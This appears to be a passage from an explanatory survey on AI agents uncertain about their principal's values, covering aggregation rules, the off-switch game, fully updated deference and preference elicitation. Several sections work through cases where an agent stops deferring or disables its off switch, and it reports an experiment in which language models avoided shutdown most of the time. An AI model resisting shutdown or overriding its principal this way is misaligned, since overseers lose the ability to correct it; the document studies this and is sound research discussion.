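| Borda scoring | Either act (tie) | Ties at any cost below 1 | Not defined |
| Minimax regret | 1/4 | 1 | 0.75 |
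| Nash bargaining | 1/2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Maximin | 3/4 | 1 | 0.75 |

An agent that averages without asking still causes the deaths. Minimax regret makes the largest possible shortfall as small as it can. The shortfall is 1 − *x* if cake is right and 3*x* if death is right, so the rule picks *x* = 1/4, where the two are equal. Maximin makes the lower of *x* and 3(1 − *x*) as high as it can, which gives *x* = 3/4. The uneven stakes push these two cautious rules in opposite directions. Minimax regret favours the deaths because missing them would be the bigger loss, while maximin favours the cake because even a small chance of three deaths is enough to raise the death candidate's value to the cake candidate's.

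The rules divide differently over Ann's fruit. If Bob must choose a purchase without randomising, he buys ten pieces of one fruit under expected utility, range normalisation or the rule of following the most probable candidate utility function. He buys the basket under Borda scoring, maximin, minimax regret or Nash bargaining. If he can randomise, maximin, minimax regret and Nash bargaining have him roll a die to choose the fruit, while a maximal lottery still selects the basket.

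### What each rule gives up for an answer

A free and reliable answer gives the agent 1 if cake is right and 3 if death is right, the best it could do in either case. Asking is therefore at least as good as any other policy under every candidate. A rule respects dominance if it never rejects such a policy for one that is worse under some candidate, so any rule that respects dominance permits asking. The simplest form of My Favourite Theory doesn't always respect dominance. Under it, an agent that favours the cake candidate is indifferent between asking and just making the cake, so it may not ask. Gustafsson and Torpman's version breaks such ties by consulting the next most probable theory, so their agent would ask.

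The rules give different results when asking reduces utility. An agent that averages the candidate utility functions will give up at most 0.5 to ask, as we worked out earlier. One that follows the most probable candidate will give up nothing, because acting at once is better than giving up utility to ask, whichever candidate it follows. Borda scoring ranks asking second under both candidates, so all three acts get the same total. With range normalisation, asking is worth 1 − *c* if cake is right and 1 − *c*/3 if death is right. The average is 1 − 2*c*/3, compared with 0.5 for not asking, so the agent will give up at most 0.75 to ask.

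Under minimax regret, asking falls short of the best result by *c* whatever the principal wants. If the agent doesn't randomize between acts, its best alternative is to cause the deaths, which could fall short by 1, so the agent will give up as much as 1 to ask. A maximin agent has the same limit, because its worst result is 1 − *c* if it asks and 0 if it takes either act. The limit is also the same under Nash bargaining, because either act leaves one candidate utility function with no gain, which makes the product of the gains 0.

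Mixing lowers these limits because it gives the agent a better alternative to asking. If *c* is 0.8, asking yields 0.2 or 2.2, while making the cake with probability 1/4 and otherwise causing the deaths yields 0.25 or 2.25. This mixture is better than asking in both cases whenever *c* is above 0.75, so an agent following any rule that respects dominance would not ask.

Maximin behaves strangely even below that limit. If *c* is 0.3, asking every time guarantees only 0.7. The agent does better by asking a third of the time and otherwise making the cake without asking, which yields 0.9 under either candidate. However small a positive cost is, a maximin agent that can randomize asks only a third of the time.

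The rules disagree most when the agent is nearly sure what its principal wants. At a credence of 0.99 in cake, an agent that averages gives up at most 0.03 for an answer, and one that normalises by range first gives up about 0.01. Under Nash bargaining with mixing, the agent asks every time only if it has to give up 0.01 or less, and asks less often as that amount rises. Minimax regret ignores credences, so it would still have the agent use up 0.7 of a cake to ask a question whose answer it almost certainly knows, even if the chance that its principal wanted deaths were one in a billion.

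## Does uncertainty about values keep an agent deferring to its principal?

A principal may want to stop an agent that is about to make a mistake, and the agent then has to decide whether to let her. An agent defers if it lets its principal overrule what it would otherwise do. The Berkeley AI researcher Stuart Russell and his colleagues argue that an agent unsure of its principal's values will defer for much the same reason that it asks about them. Their critics reply that it will stop deferring once it is confident enough about those values.

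### One reward that only the principal knows

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a game in which a human and a robot act in the same world and watch each other's actions. Researchers now usually call it an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where *s* is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the two players' actions, and θ describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a credence for each value that θ might have, so each value plays the part of a candidate utility function.

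The name comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine observes someone's behaviour and infers what reward would explain it. A robot that watches a woman make coffee every morning should learn that she wants coffee, but it shouldn't start wanting coffee itself. In an assistance game, the robot's goal is always to maximise her reward, and learning about θ only makes it better at pursuing that goal.

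Designers don't have to add separate rewards for asking, watching or accepting correction. In cake or death, the agent asks because the answer is worth 0.5, and the principal answers honestly because she gets the same reward. If the agent sees her buying flour, it has evidence for the cake utility function before she says anything. If she tries to stop it from doing something, that is also evidence about which utility function is correct.

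The human also has a reason to teach the robot what she values. In one example, she makes two items of office supplies, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.51 and the robot starts out thinking every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If she makes two paperclips, they are worth 1.02 to her, but the robot concludes only that θ is above one half and makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her two items are worth 1, or 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, or 4.1 more.

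### The off-switch game

In cake or death, neither act is worse than doing nothing under either candidate, so the principal gains nothing by simply switching the agent off. An off switch is useful when an act could do harm. Suppose the agent is clearing out its principal's garage and finds some old boxes. It has a credence of 0.6 that she wants them gone, which would make throwing them away worth +10, and a credence of 0.4 that she wants to keep them, which would make throwing them away worth −10.

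Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, give an agent in this position three options. It can act at once, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the act and wait while the principal decides whether to switch it off. If she always decides correctly, the first and last options are worth

acting: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

waiting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

They prove that waiting is never worse than acting or not acting if the principal allows exactly those acts that are good for her. Let U be the act's unknown utility. Waiting gives the agent U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, so its expected utility is at least as high as that of either other option. It is strictly higher if the agent thinks the act could be either good or bad. The argument closely resembles Good's theorem.

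The result holds because the principal's decision to switch the agent off depends on what the act is worth to her. Lightning could also switch the agent off, but it is as likely to stop a good plan as a bad one, so the agent has no reason to leave itself exposed to it.

### A principal who makes mistakes

Now suppose the principal decides wrongly with probability *e*, whether or not she wants the boxes gone. Waiting is then worth

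0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only if *e* is below 0.4. More generally, if the agent's credence that the act is good is *p*, and *p* is at least one half, waiting is worth 10(p − e) and acting is worth 10(2p − 1). The advantage of waiting is

10(1 − p − e)

The agent thinks its own guess has a 1 − p chance of being wrong, so it defers as long as it thinks the principal is less likely than that to be wrong.

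| Credence that the act is good | Acting | Waiting, if she never errs | Waiting, if she errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

Sometimes refusing to defer is sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. They also study a principal who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the agent's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting over its next best option is

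σ² × E(s) − |μ| × P(C)

Here *s* is how steeply the principal's chance of allowing the act rises with the act's utility, and C is the event that she overrules the agent's best guess. The second term is what the agent would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. The first term grows with the agent's uncertainty, but designers can't simply make the agent as uncertain as possible. In simulations, an agent that was less sure than its evidence warranted was less useful to the human, and the loss was greater when the agent had more acts to choose from.

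An agent may stop deferring if its principal has even a small chance of answering wrongly. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) adapts an example of Russell's in which an assistant, Rob, considers booking Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the hotel's utility to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once has an expected utility of 40, and waiting for a perfect answer has an expected utility of 40.5. If Alice's answer is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob books without waiting.

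This is consistent with Good's theorem, because deferring differs from learning. If Rob could hear Alice's answer and then decide for himself, he would lose nothing by listening, but at an error rate of 2% he would book the hotel whatever she said. He might disable an off switch that he can't ignore because it takes that choice away from him.

A principal who never errs may still lack information that the agent has. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an agent obtains some code to delete a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the agent knows which version the code is for. We can illustrate the problem with our own utilities for running the code:

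| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| She has the old version | 3 | −5 |
| She has the new version | 1 | 5 |

All four cases are equally likely. If the agent always waits, the principal does best to stop it when she has the old version and allow it otherwise, for an average of 1.5. If the agent instead runs old-version code immediately and waits only with new-version code, she can infer which code it has, and the average rises to 2.25. Always waiting would also average 2.25 if the agent could show her the code, so this reason for not deferring exists only because it can't.

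### Fully updated deference

An agent's uncertainty shrinks as it learns. The online encyclopedia Arbital, which covers AI alignment, sets out an argument in *Problem of fully updated deference* that the agent will also defer less. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes this argument as a reply from MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's research organisation, to Russell's group.

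In the argument's main example, an AI gives each of three candidate utility functions a credence of one third. It begins to pursue the first and sees its programmers walking towards the off switch. It concludes that the first is wrong and gives the other two a credence of one half each. To add numbers to the example, suppose the best compromise the AI can find is worth 40 under either remaining candidate. If the programmers would achieve 70 under either candidate with the AI off, the AI would rather be switched off than pursue the compromise.

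But it could instead avoid the switch, study its programmers until it knows which candidate is correct, and then pursue that one. If it is better at this than they are, it might achieve 100, so it resists.

The agent in the garage could reason in the same way. Suppose its principal errs 10% of the time, and her old emails indicate whether she wants the boxes but have a 5% chance of misleading the agent, independent of her own errors. Leaving the decision to her has an expected value of 5. Reading the emails, proposing the act only if they support it, and then waiting for her decision raises this to 5.11. Disabling the switch and following the emails raises it to 5.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their result assumes that the principal's decision is the agent's only source of information about what she wants.

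Once the agent has learned everything it can, it gains nothing from asking its principal again. The last row of the table shows that if the agent is certain the act is good, waiting for the principal is at best as good as acting, and is worse if there is any chance the principal will make an error. Arbital adds that a capable agent may be able to predict what it will eventually learn, and so may resist its principal long before it has finished learning.

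Designers could not keep the agent deferring by making it believe that it can never find out which candidate utility function is correct. The agent defers only because it expects its programmers to do well under whichever candidate is correct. Their actions must therefore depend on which one is correct, so the agent can learn from watching them. If no observation could tell it which candidate is correct, the agent would eventually act on a fixed average of the candidates and have no reason to defer.

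If the agent has learned correctly, its principal loses nothing by this, and in the garage example she gains. The danger is that the agent becomes certain of something false. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It might gladly ask people which colour they like, but no answer would make it give up the paperclips.

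The two sides therefore disagree largely about what deference is for. Yudkowsky's side wants a safeguard that still works if the designers have given the agent the wrong candidate utility functions or the wrong rule for learning about them. Uncertainty can't provide that safeguard, because what the agent remains uncertain about depends on those same choices. Russell's side sees representing the uncertainty properly as part of the designers' job.

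### Does a request to stop carry enough information?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent may know exactly what its principal wants but lack a fact that she knows, and so choose something she can see will be disastrous. The agent could then learn about the facts from her objection, even though it had nothing left to learn about her values.

Thorstad (2026) develops a related defence in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. He argues that an urgent request to shut down should raise an agent's credence that carrying on would lead to catastrophe, and a catastrophe is so bad that even a small increase may be enough to make the agent stop. He adds that an agent that cares about people's preferences may also dislike defying a request. He gives the example of his dog, who would rather eat the disgusting things it finds on walks but drops them when told to.

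We can check the first point by changing the stakes. Suppose the act is worth G if it is good and −L if it is bad. Waiting is then better than acting if

L / G > [p / (1 − p)] × [e / (1 − e)]

With G at 10, an agent that is 99% sure of itself (*p* = 0.99) will defer to a principal who errs one time in ten (*e* = 0.1) if L is above 110, which is eleven times the possible benefit. Once the agent is 99.99% sure, L has to exceed about 11,000. Large stakes can therefore make deference last longer, but the agent can still learn enough to stop deferring. Large stakes can also count against deference if the agent thinks that stopping would be catastrophic.

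Arbital describes a deeper difficulty. An agent that sees people reaching for the off switch can revise its beliefs and carry on with a new plan. To stop for good, it would have to believe that its reasoning will still go wrong after it accounts for their objection, and nobody has shown how to give an agent that belief.

Experiments on language models don't settle whether uncertainty about values keeps an agent deferring to its principal. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling the models to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later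 eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Nothing in the task suggested that carrying on would hurt anyone, so we can learn little from these results about whether a model would treat a request to stop as evidence of harm.

### When the agent's model is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that one programming error can remove an agent's reason to defer. In his game, a risky act is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe act is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has got a sign wrong, so that the agent scores the −50 as +54. A faulty agent takes the risky act whatever the human says, because both of the utility functions it considers possible favour that act. The human therefore loses 50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the expected result by 2.5. Since the human can never gain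 more than 2 in the other cases, the expected result is negative.

An off switch doesn't help if the faulty agent decides for itself whether to obey. If the designers hard-code the agent to obey, the human can ask for the safe act and switch off any agent that does something else, which gives an expected utility of 0.9. But an agent that can avoid the place where the switch works will do so. A safeguard that needs the whole prior to be right is likely to fail when people need it most. Carey thinks a shutdown command should still work even if everything except one small, carefully checked piece of code is faulty.

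*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares an agent that always follows orders with one that uses them to infer what its principal wants. If the principal sometimes gives bad orders and the second agent's model of her is right, the second agent does better, but only because it sometimes disobeys. It obeys less as it learns what she wants, until it follows only her good orders.

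In the garage example, an overconfident agent can do worse by disobeying. Suppose the principal errs 10% of the time and the agent becomes 95% sure that the boxes should go. If such guesses are right 95% of the time, acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth 8.5, so disobeying gains 0.5. If they are right only 60% of the time, acting is worth 2 and deferring is worth 5, so disobeying loses 3.

In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that an agent whose model left out something the human cared about obeyed too little, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. An agent whose model included irrelevant things obeyed more than it needed to but still did well in the end. They therefore recommend including too many possible concerns in the agent's model rather than too few.

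Russell and his colleagues also devised a test for whether an agent's model leaves out something its principal cares about. The agent obeys its first ten orders regardless, and for each one it checks whether it would have obeyed if that had been the only order it had heard. An agent that has a good model and uses the estimation method they recommend would almost always have obeyed. If the agent often wouldn't have, it concludes that its model is wrong and keeps obeying. The researchers think agents should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

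An agent can also be hard to correct because it reads its principal too literally. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a robot helps someone build one of two block shapes. For the first shape, she has to put the next block at the side. For the second, the side and the top are equally good. Let *b* be the robot's credence in the first shape. If it assumes that she is simply building, and chooses at random between equally good moves, then seeing a block at the side raises its credence to

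2b / (1 + b)

This is below one half if *b* is below 1/3. If she wants the first shape and the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure that she wants the second, she has no move that will stop it from building the wrong one.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac instead have the robot assume that she chooses her moves to inform it. Someone who wanted the second shape would put the block on top, because putting it at the side would be ambiguous. So if she puts it at the side, the robot infers that she wants the first shape. She can therefore correct the robot with one move, however sure it was of the wrong shape. This works only if the right shape is among the robot's candidates.

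### Deference that doesn't depend on one utility function

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) give the agent examples of the human's choices to learn from before it decides whether to defer. They prove that if the human sometimes errs, the agent will remain under her supervision only if it tracks its uncertainty about her utility function. An agent that keeps only its best estimate behaves as though *p* were 1.

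They also prove that a human can look irrational just because the system makes her choose. Someone who can't compare two holidays may pick one today and the other tomorrow. Suppose 30% of a principal's choices are like this and she makes them at random. An agent that assumes she has a complete ranking will treat about half of these choices, or 15% of the total, as mistakes. By the earlier rule, it will stop deferring once it is more than 85% sure of its own guess, even though she has made no mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues would let her say that she can't choose, and have the agent represent her preferences as incomplete.

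For shutdown, they propose a stronger rule that gives the instruction lexical priority. The agent first compares acts by whether they obey the instruction, and considers their other effects only to break ties. No amount of utility can then outweigh an order to stop, however sure the agent is. They admit that an agent would find this priority hard to learn from people's choices.

Elliott Thornley has proposed making the agent's preferences incomplete. The agent would have no preference between outcomes in which it runs for different lengths of time, so it would have no reason to prolong its own operation. *The Veto Variable* points out that this approach doesn't require uncertainty about values.

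Thorstad objects that such an agent would be much less useful. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents on this principle to collect coins in small grids. When a game lasts two moves, or five if the agent presses a button, their method trains the agent to choose each length half the time, even if the longer game offers a thousand times as many coins. Whether this loss of usefulness is justified depends on how likely ordinary agents are to resist shutdown when it matters, and Thorstad thinks existing arguments haven't shown that they would.

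### When should a principal delegate?

A principal can also ask which decisions to hand over to the agent. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025), the answer depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match hers, and what it is able to do.

If a principal and her agent share the same values, she should be willing to delegate every possible decision to the agent only if she totally trusts its beliefs. Total trust means that, for any quantity, if she learned that the agent expects it to be at least *t*, she would expect that too. If their values may differ, the condition is stricter. Whenever she would prefer one act to another after learning the agent's beliefs and values, the agent must have the same preference.

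Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. Suppose someone will offer the principal a bet that costs *x* and pays 1 if it rains, and she thinks rain as likely as not. Her agent shares her values and will have a credence in rain of either 0.6 or 0.4. She believes it is so underconfident that rain is certain if its credence is 0.6 and impossible if its credence is 0.4. She should let the agent decide whether to take the bet, whatever *x* is. If the bet costs 0.55, she would refuse it herself, while the agent would accept only when it was going to rain. If the bet costs 0.9, the agent will refuse even when its credence is 0.6, though she would accept if she knew that credence. But she would have refused without the agent, so she loses nothing by delegating.

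A more capable agent also faces different decisions. Herrmann and colleagues show that a principal may reasonably prefer a capable agent with somewhat different values to a perfectly aligned one that can do little. She may also reasonably refuse to delegate to an agent that would handle her present decisions well, if its abilities would lead it into worse situations, such as high-stakes automated negotiations.

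An agent and its principal can disagree about who should decide even if they want exactly the same thing. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that the boxes should go and knows that its principal errs 5% of the time. It values acting at 9.8 and waiting at 9.4. The principal has seen the agent make such guesses before and thinks they are right only 70% of the time, so she values acting at 4 and waiting at 6.5. To maximize the same utility function, she should keep the switch, but the agent has a reason to disable it.

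## What if the principal has no settled utility function?

Asking which utility function is correct makes sense only if one of them is. A principal may care about several things that she can't trade off at any fixed rate. She may form a preference only when someone asks for it, or want different things at different times. In each case she can still give an answer, but an agent that assumes the answer reports a settled preference may serve her badly.

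### Values with no exchange rate

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes someone who has to choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option and yet not think them equally good. If they were equally good to her, adding a free flight to the second would settle the choice, but she will probably be as torn as before. No single utility function can represent this, because it must rate the options equally or rate one higher.

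An agent that averages over candidate utility functions would misread a principal who is torn between freedom and security, because it would treat her as if she had settled wishes that it didn't know. Suppose she is choosing between two places to live, and the agent gives a credence of one half to a candidate that favours freedom and one half to a candidate that favours security. If the two places come out level, adding a free flight to one of them would decide where she lives, even though she may still be torn.

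*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) builds on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's argument that liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values have no common measure. If Berlin was right, these values have no correct weights for the agent to learn. Philosophers still dispute this, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experimental evidence for the weaker claim that people sometimes neither prefer one of two options nor consider them equal.

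### Levi's rule

In *Hard Choices*, Levi (1986) argued that people often have to act before they have reconciled their values, and that a rational act need only be "admissible", not optimal. The chapter *Value Structures* gives the example of Jones, who owes Smith money and accepts that he should repay it. This commitment ranks paying by cash and paying by cheque above not paying, but does not rank cash against cheque. A person's commitments therefore usually permit several utility functions. An option is admissible if at least one permissible function ranks it best.

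Levi (2006), in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, adds that if two utility functions are permissible, every weighted average of them should be too. Suppose a principal who cares about both honesty and kindness wants her agent to write to a friend about his bad novel.

| Letter | Honesty | Kindness |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 1 | 0 |
| Flattering | 0 | 1 |
| Vague | 0.4 | 0.4 |
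| Tactful | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Let *w* be the weight on kindness. The blunt letter scores 1 − *w* and the flattering one scores *w*, so one of them always scores at least 0.5. This means the vague letter is never best, so Levi's rule forbids it. The rule permits the other three because each is best for some *w*: the blunt letter below 0.3, the tactful one between 0.3 and 0.7, and the flattering one above 0.7. If the agent could send only the blunt letter or the vague one, the vague letter would be best for any *w* above 0.6, and the rule would permit it. Levi accepts that whether an option is permitted can depend on the alternatives.

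In cake or death, suppose the principal values both cakes and deaths and has no exchange rate between them. With a weight of *w* on deaths, the cake scores 1 − w and three deaths score 3w. The cake is best if *w* is below 1/4 and the deaths are best if it is above, so both acts are admissible under Levi's rule. Changing the units of either function would move the threshold but leave both acts admissible. The rule therefore needs no common scale, but it doesn't tell the agent which act to choose.

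Levi denied that someone can suspend judgement between two utility functions by giving each a credence. Someone who gives each a credence of one half and maximises the average still has a definite ranking, as the commenter on Dewey's formula pointed out. Levi concluded that utility functions are neither true nor false. But he allowed that a claim about what someone's values are can be true or false, and our agent's credences are about claims of that kind. The agent can consistently be 60% sure that its principal has settled on cakes, 10% sure that she has settled on deaths and 30% sure that she is torn, but it would be wrong to leave out the last possibility.

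It also matters why the principal is torn. London and Mohseni report that Levi recognised two reasons: she may not have had time to reconcile her values, or there may be no unique exchange rate between them. They add that some moral theories forbid such an exchange, such as Kantian theories on which a person has no price. More time would help in the first case, but might not in the others.

### Principles that no ranking can satisfy

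A principal can also hold principles that no utility function satisfies. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, takes examples from population ethics, which compares populations of different sizes. One theorem, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, concerns four conditions that can be put roughly like this:

- Some equal population of very happy people is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.
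- Making everyone happier and adding people whose lives are worth living doesn't make a population worse.
- If a happy group lives alongside a large enough group of people who are much worse off, it is at least as good for everyone to be equal at a level slightly above the bottom.
- If two equal populations are the same size, the happier one is better.

Each condition sounds reasonable, but they cannot all be true. Suppose we take the very happy population from the first condition, make its members slightly happier, and add an enormous number of people whose lives are barely worth living. By the second condition, the result is no worse. If we then bring everyone to a level just above the bottom, the result is at least as good by the third condition. If we finally make everyone very slightly happier, the result is better by the fourth. The last population is therefore better than the first,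 although its members' lives are still barely worth living, and the first condition rules that out.

Eckersley argues that an agent can't avoid the conflict by learning from people's choices instead of stated principles, because the choices will reflect the same conflict. One remedy is to leave some comparisons open. The agent has to leave at least two open, because if only one were open, the other three would settle it. Another remedy is to spread credence over complete rankings. Every ranking breaks at least one condition, so the probabilities of breaking each condition add up to at least 1. With four conditions, at least one must have a probability of at least a quarter of being broken.

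This problem arises for a system that allocates doctors' time or plans for future generations, but not for an agent that only bakes cakes. Some philosophers avoid the circularity by rejecting one of the conditions, and a principal who did the same could again have a consistent ranking. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into a powerful system while people disagree so much about it.

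### Preferences formed by the question

Sometimes the principal has no view until someone asks for one, so her answer can depend on how the question is asked. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) discusses preference reversals, in which someone chooses one option but rates another higher. An agent that asked such a principal to choose would become more confident in a different candidate utility function than an agent that asked her for ratings, even though she answered honestly both times.

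She may also have no view at all. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to questions on several political issues were only weakly related to their later answers to the same questions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for similar inconsistency among people who rate AI responses. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful. This shows that inconsistent raters affect the results, though not that the remaining raters are right. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people often have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

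Asking someone to explain her answer may not reveal the problem. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of AI responses and then justify their choices. In 200 cases, the justification page presented the rejected response as their choice. Participants detected only 9% of these swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that explained how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The substituted answer wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

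Few people have strong feelings about such texts. In earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes, participants detected between a third and a half of the swaps. Some of Wu's participants also gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they may have partly remembered it. But an agent can't confirm an answer just by getting the principal to defend it.

In the cake or death problem, the principal's answer was worth 0.5 because it depended on which candidate utility function was correct. If the principal has no view and says the first thing that comes to mind, her answer is worth nothing. But if she makes up her mind while answering and stands by it afterwards, the agent should do as she says, just as a waiter should bring what a diner ordered even if the diner decided on the spot.

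### Preferences that change

If a principal stops ordering prawns because she discovers she is allergic to them, the agent can handle the change by aiming for what she would want if fully informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for every change of preference. People's tastes drift, and they sometimes change their own values deliberately, for example by practising an art form so that they will appreciate it more. Their new preferences needn't be better informed than their old ones.

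Suppose a 25-year-old principal asks an agent to manage her savings. She wants to travel now, but at 40 she will want a house. One utility function is correct now and another will be correct later, and neither specifies how much weight each age should get. Carroll and colleagues found serious faults in all eight objectives they considered for such cases, and they treat whether to serve past, present or future preferences as a question that designers have to answer.

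Spizzirri argues that the meaning of a value can change too. Designers might train an assistant to get its users' consent, and define consent as explicit approval. The assistant then becomes part of people's lives, and they approve things they would have refused if they hadn't grown attached to it. The original definition doesn't settle whether this counts as consent. Spizzirri concludes that specifying values becomes dangerous when people stop revising the specification. However, the designers might have rejected such approval from the start if someone had described it. In that case the value hasn't changed, and they had never needed to draw the distinction.

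### What a richer set of candidates can represent

Defenders of value learning can reply that these candidates were too simple. A utility function can score a whole course of events instead of one moment at a time, so it can give weight to keeping a promise or to what someone will want at 40. For a torn principal, Benavoli and colleagues would replace the single payoff in an assistance game with a list, one payoff for each utility function. An agent that combined this list with Levi's rule could recognise that she was torn, and it wouldn't choose where she lived on the basis of a free flight.

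An agent with a list of payoffs still has to choose an act. Spizzirri points out that it must weight the values after all, pick arbitrarily, or ask a person every time. Picking arbitrarily may be fine for a choice between cash and cheque. But someone who is torn about emigrating could reasonably object if her agent tossed a coin, because she may want to make that decision herself.

Risk makes the problem harder. Doody proves in *Hard Choices Made Harder* that when outcomes are uncertain and their values may be incommensurable, no decision theory can satisfy all of a handful of individually plausible constraints.

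A richer set of candidate utility functions also can't supply a preference the principal hasn't formed, or show how she would apply her current values to an option she has never considered.

### Refining the options first

London and Mohseni study someone who can improve a decision by thinking about her options in more detail. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange, and both want it. At first they see only two possibilities, to divide it or to fight over it, and any gain for one looks like a loss for the other. Then they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. If each takes the part they want, both do better than they expected to by dividing the orange. If each cares only about that part, both get twice as much as they would from half the orange. If both wanted only the rind, thinking about the parts wouldn't help.

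They model this as splitting an option A into two more specific versions. Let u₁ and u₂ be the utilities the person would give these versions after thinking about them, and let *q* be the probability that choosing A without further thought would lead to the first version. She doesn't yet know these numbers, but has beliefs about what they might be. The *refinement reflection principle* requires that

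U₀(A) = E[ q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂ ]

The left side is the utility she gives A now, and the right side is the utility she expects to give it after thinking. Skyrms found that Good's theorem assumes an agent trusts its later credences, and this condition extends that assumption to utilities.

Now suppose that A is her best current option and that the two versions might differ in utility. London and Mohseni prove that refining A first then has a strictly positive expected value, if it is free. After refining it, she can pick the better version, and the larger of two different numbers is always greater than any average that gives weight to both. So

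E[ the larger of u₁ and u₂ ] > U₀(A)

Suppose our principal wants a cake and has never thought about the flavour. A cake is worth 1 to her. She thinks it equally likely that, on reflection, lemon would be worth 1.4 and chocolate 0.6, or the reverse. She can expect 1 if the agent picks a flavour at random, but she gets 1.4 if she thinks about it first.

The proof resembles Good's, but Good's agent chooses from a fixed list of acts, while this person discovers finer ones. When thinking takes effort and each further refinement is expected to help less than the last, she should stop once the next one would not be worth the effort.

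The result depends on the reflection principle, which requires her to trust her later judgement. If thinking predictably made cake less appealing, so that lemon fell to 0.9 and chocolate to 0.5, even the better flavour would be worth less than the 1 she started with. If thinking predictably made cake more appealing, the gain might not be real. For example, a salesperson's questions could leave a customer rating every cake at 1.4 without helping her choose a better one. London and Mohseni also exclude experiences that transform what someone values, so their theorem covers values she hasn't worked out in detail, but not values that change.

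Refinement can sometimes resolve a conflict between values without weighing them. Suppose our letter writer thinks she must choose between honesty and flattery, and then considers different ways of being honest. If praising the dialogue and explaining how to fix the ending would be kinder than flattery and more honest than a list of faults, she doesn't need to decide how much each value matters. London and Mohseni prove that this happens with positive probability, but they assume her beliefs already allow for such an option. The theorem gives no reason to expect one in every dilemma, and the person choosing between freedom and security may never find one.

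### Questions that help the principal decide

A question can therefore be useful even if the principal doesn't already have an answer. If the agent asks the letter writer whether she prefers honesty or kindness, she can only pick a side. If it asks what she hopes her friend will do after reading the letter, she may realise that she wants him to rewrite the ending, and the agent can then write a letter that helps him do it.

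We can add this to the cake or death problem. At even credences, asking "cake or death?" has an expected utility of 2. If the principal says "cake", the agent can also ask who the cake is for, which may help her work out that it should be lemon. With the utilities above, the second question raises the expected utility by 0.2, to 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.2, even though she couldn't have told the agent the flavour when it first asked.

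Such questions can also steer her. Kanwal and Tran warn that satisfying people's stated preferences doesn't show whether a system respected their judgement or shaped it. Wu suggests having people state their criteria before they choose. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking again later, with different wording and the options in a different order. If the principal says "lemon" only when the agent mentions lemon first, her answer reflects how the agent asked more than what she prefers.

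## Do language-model agents ask when they should?

An agent that is willing to ask still has to choose a question. Long before language models, researchers studied how to choose questions for software that helped people make medical decisions or shop online.

### Choosing the most valuable question

*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes a program designed to help pregnant women decide whether to have a test for conditions such as Down's syndrome. Both available tests raised the risk of miscarriage, and the more accurate one raised it more. The best choice depends on how a woman feels about a miscarriage compared with having a child with Down's syndrome, but doctors often used one utility function for everybody and recommended testing to all women over 35.

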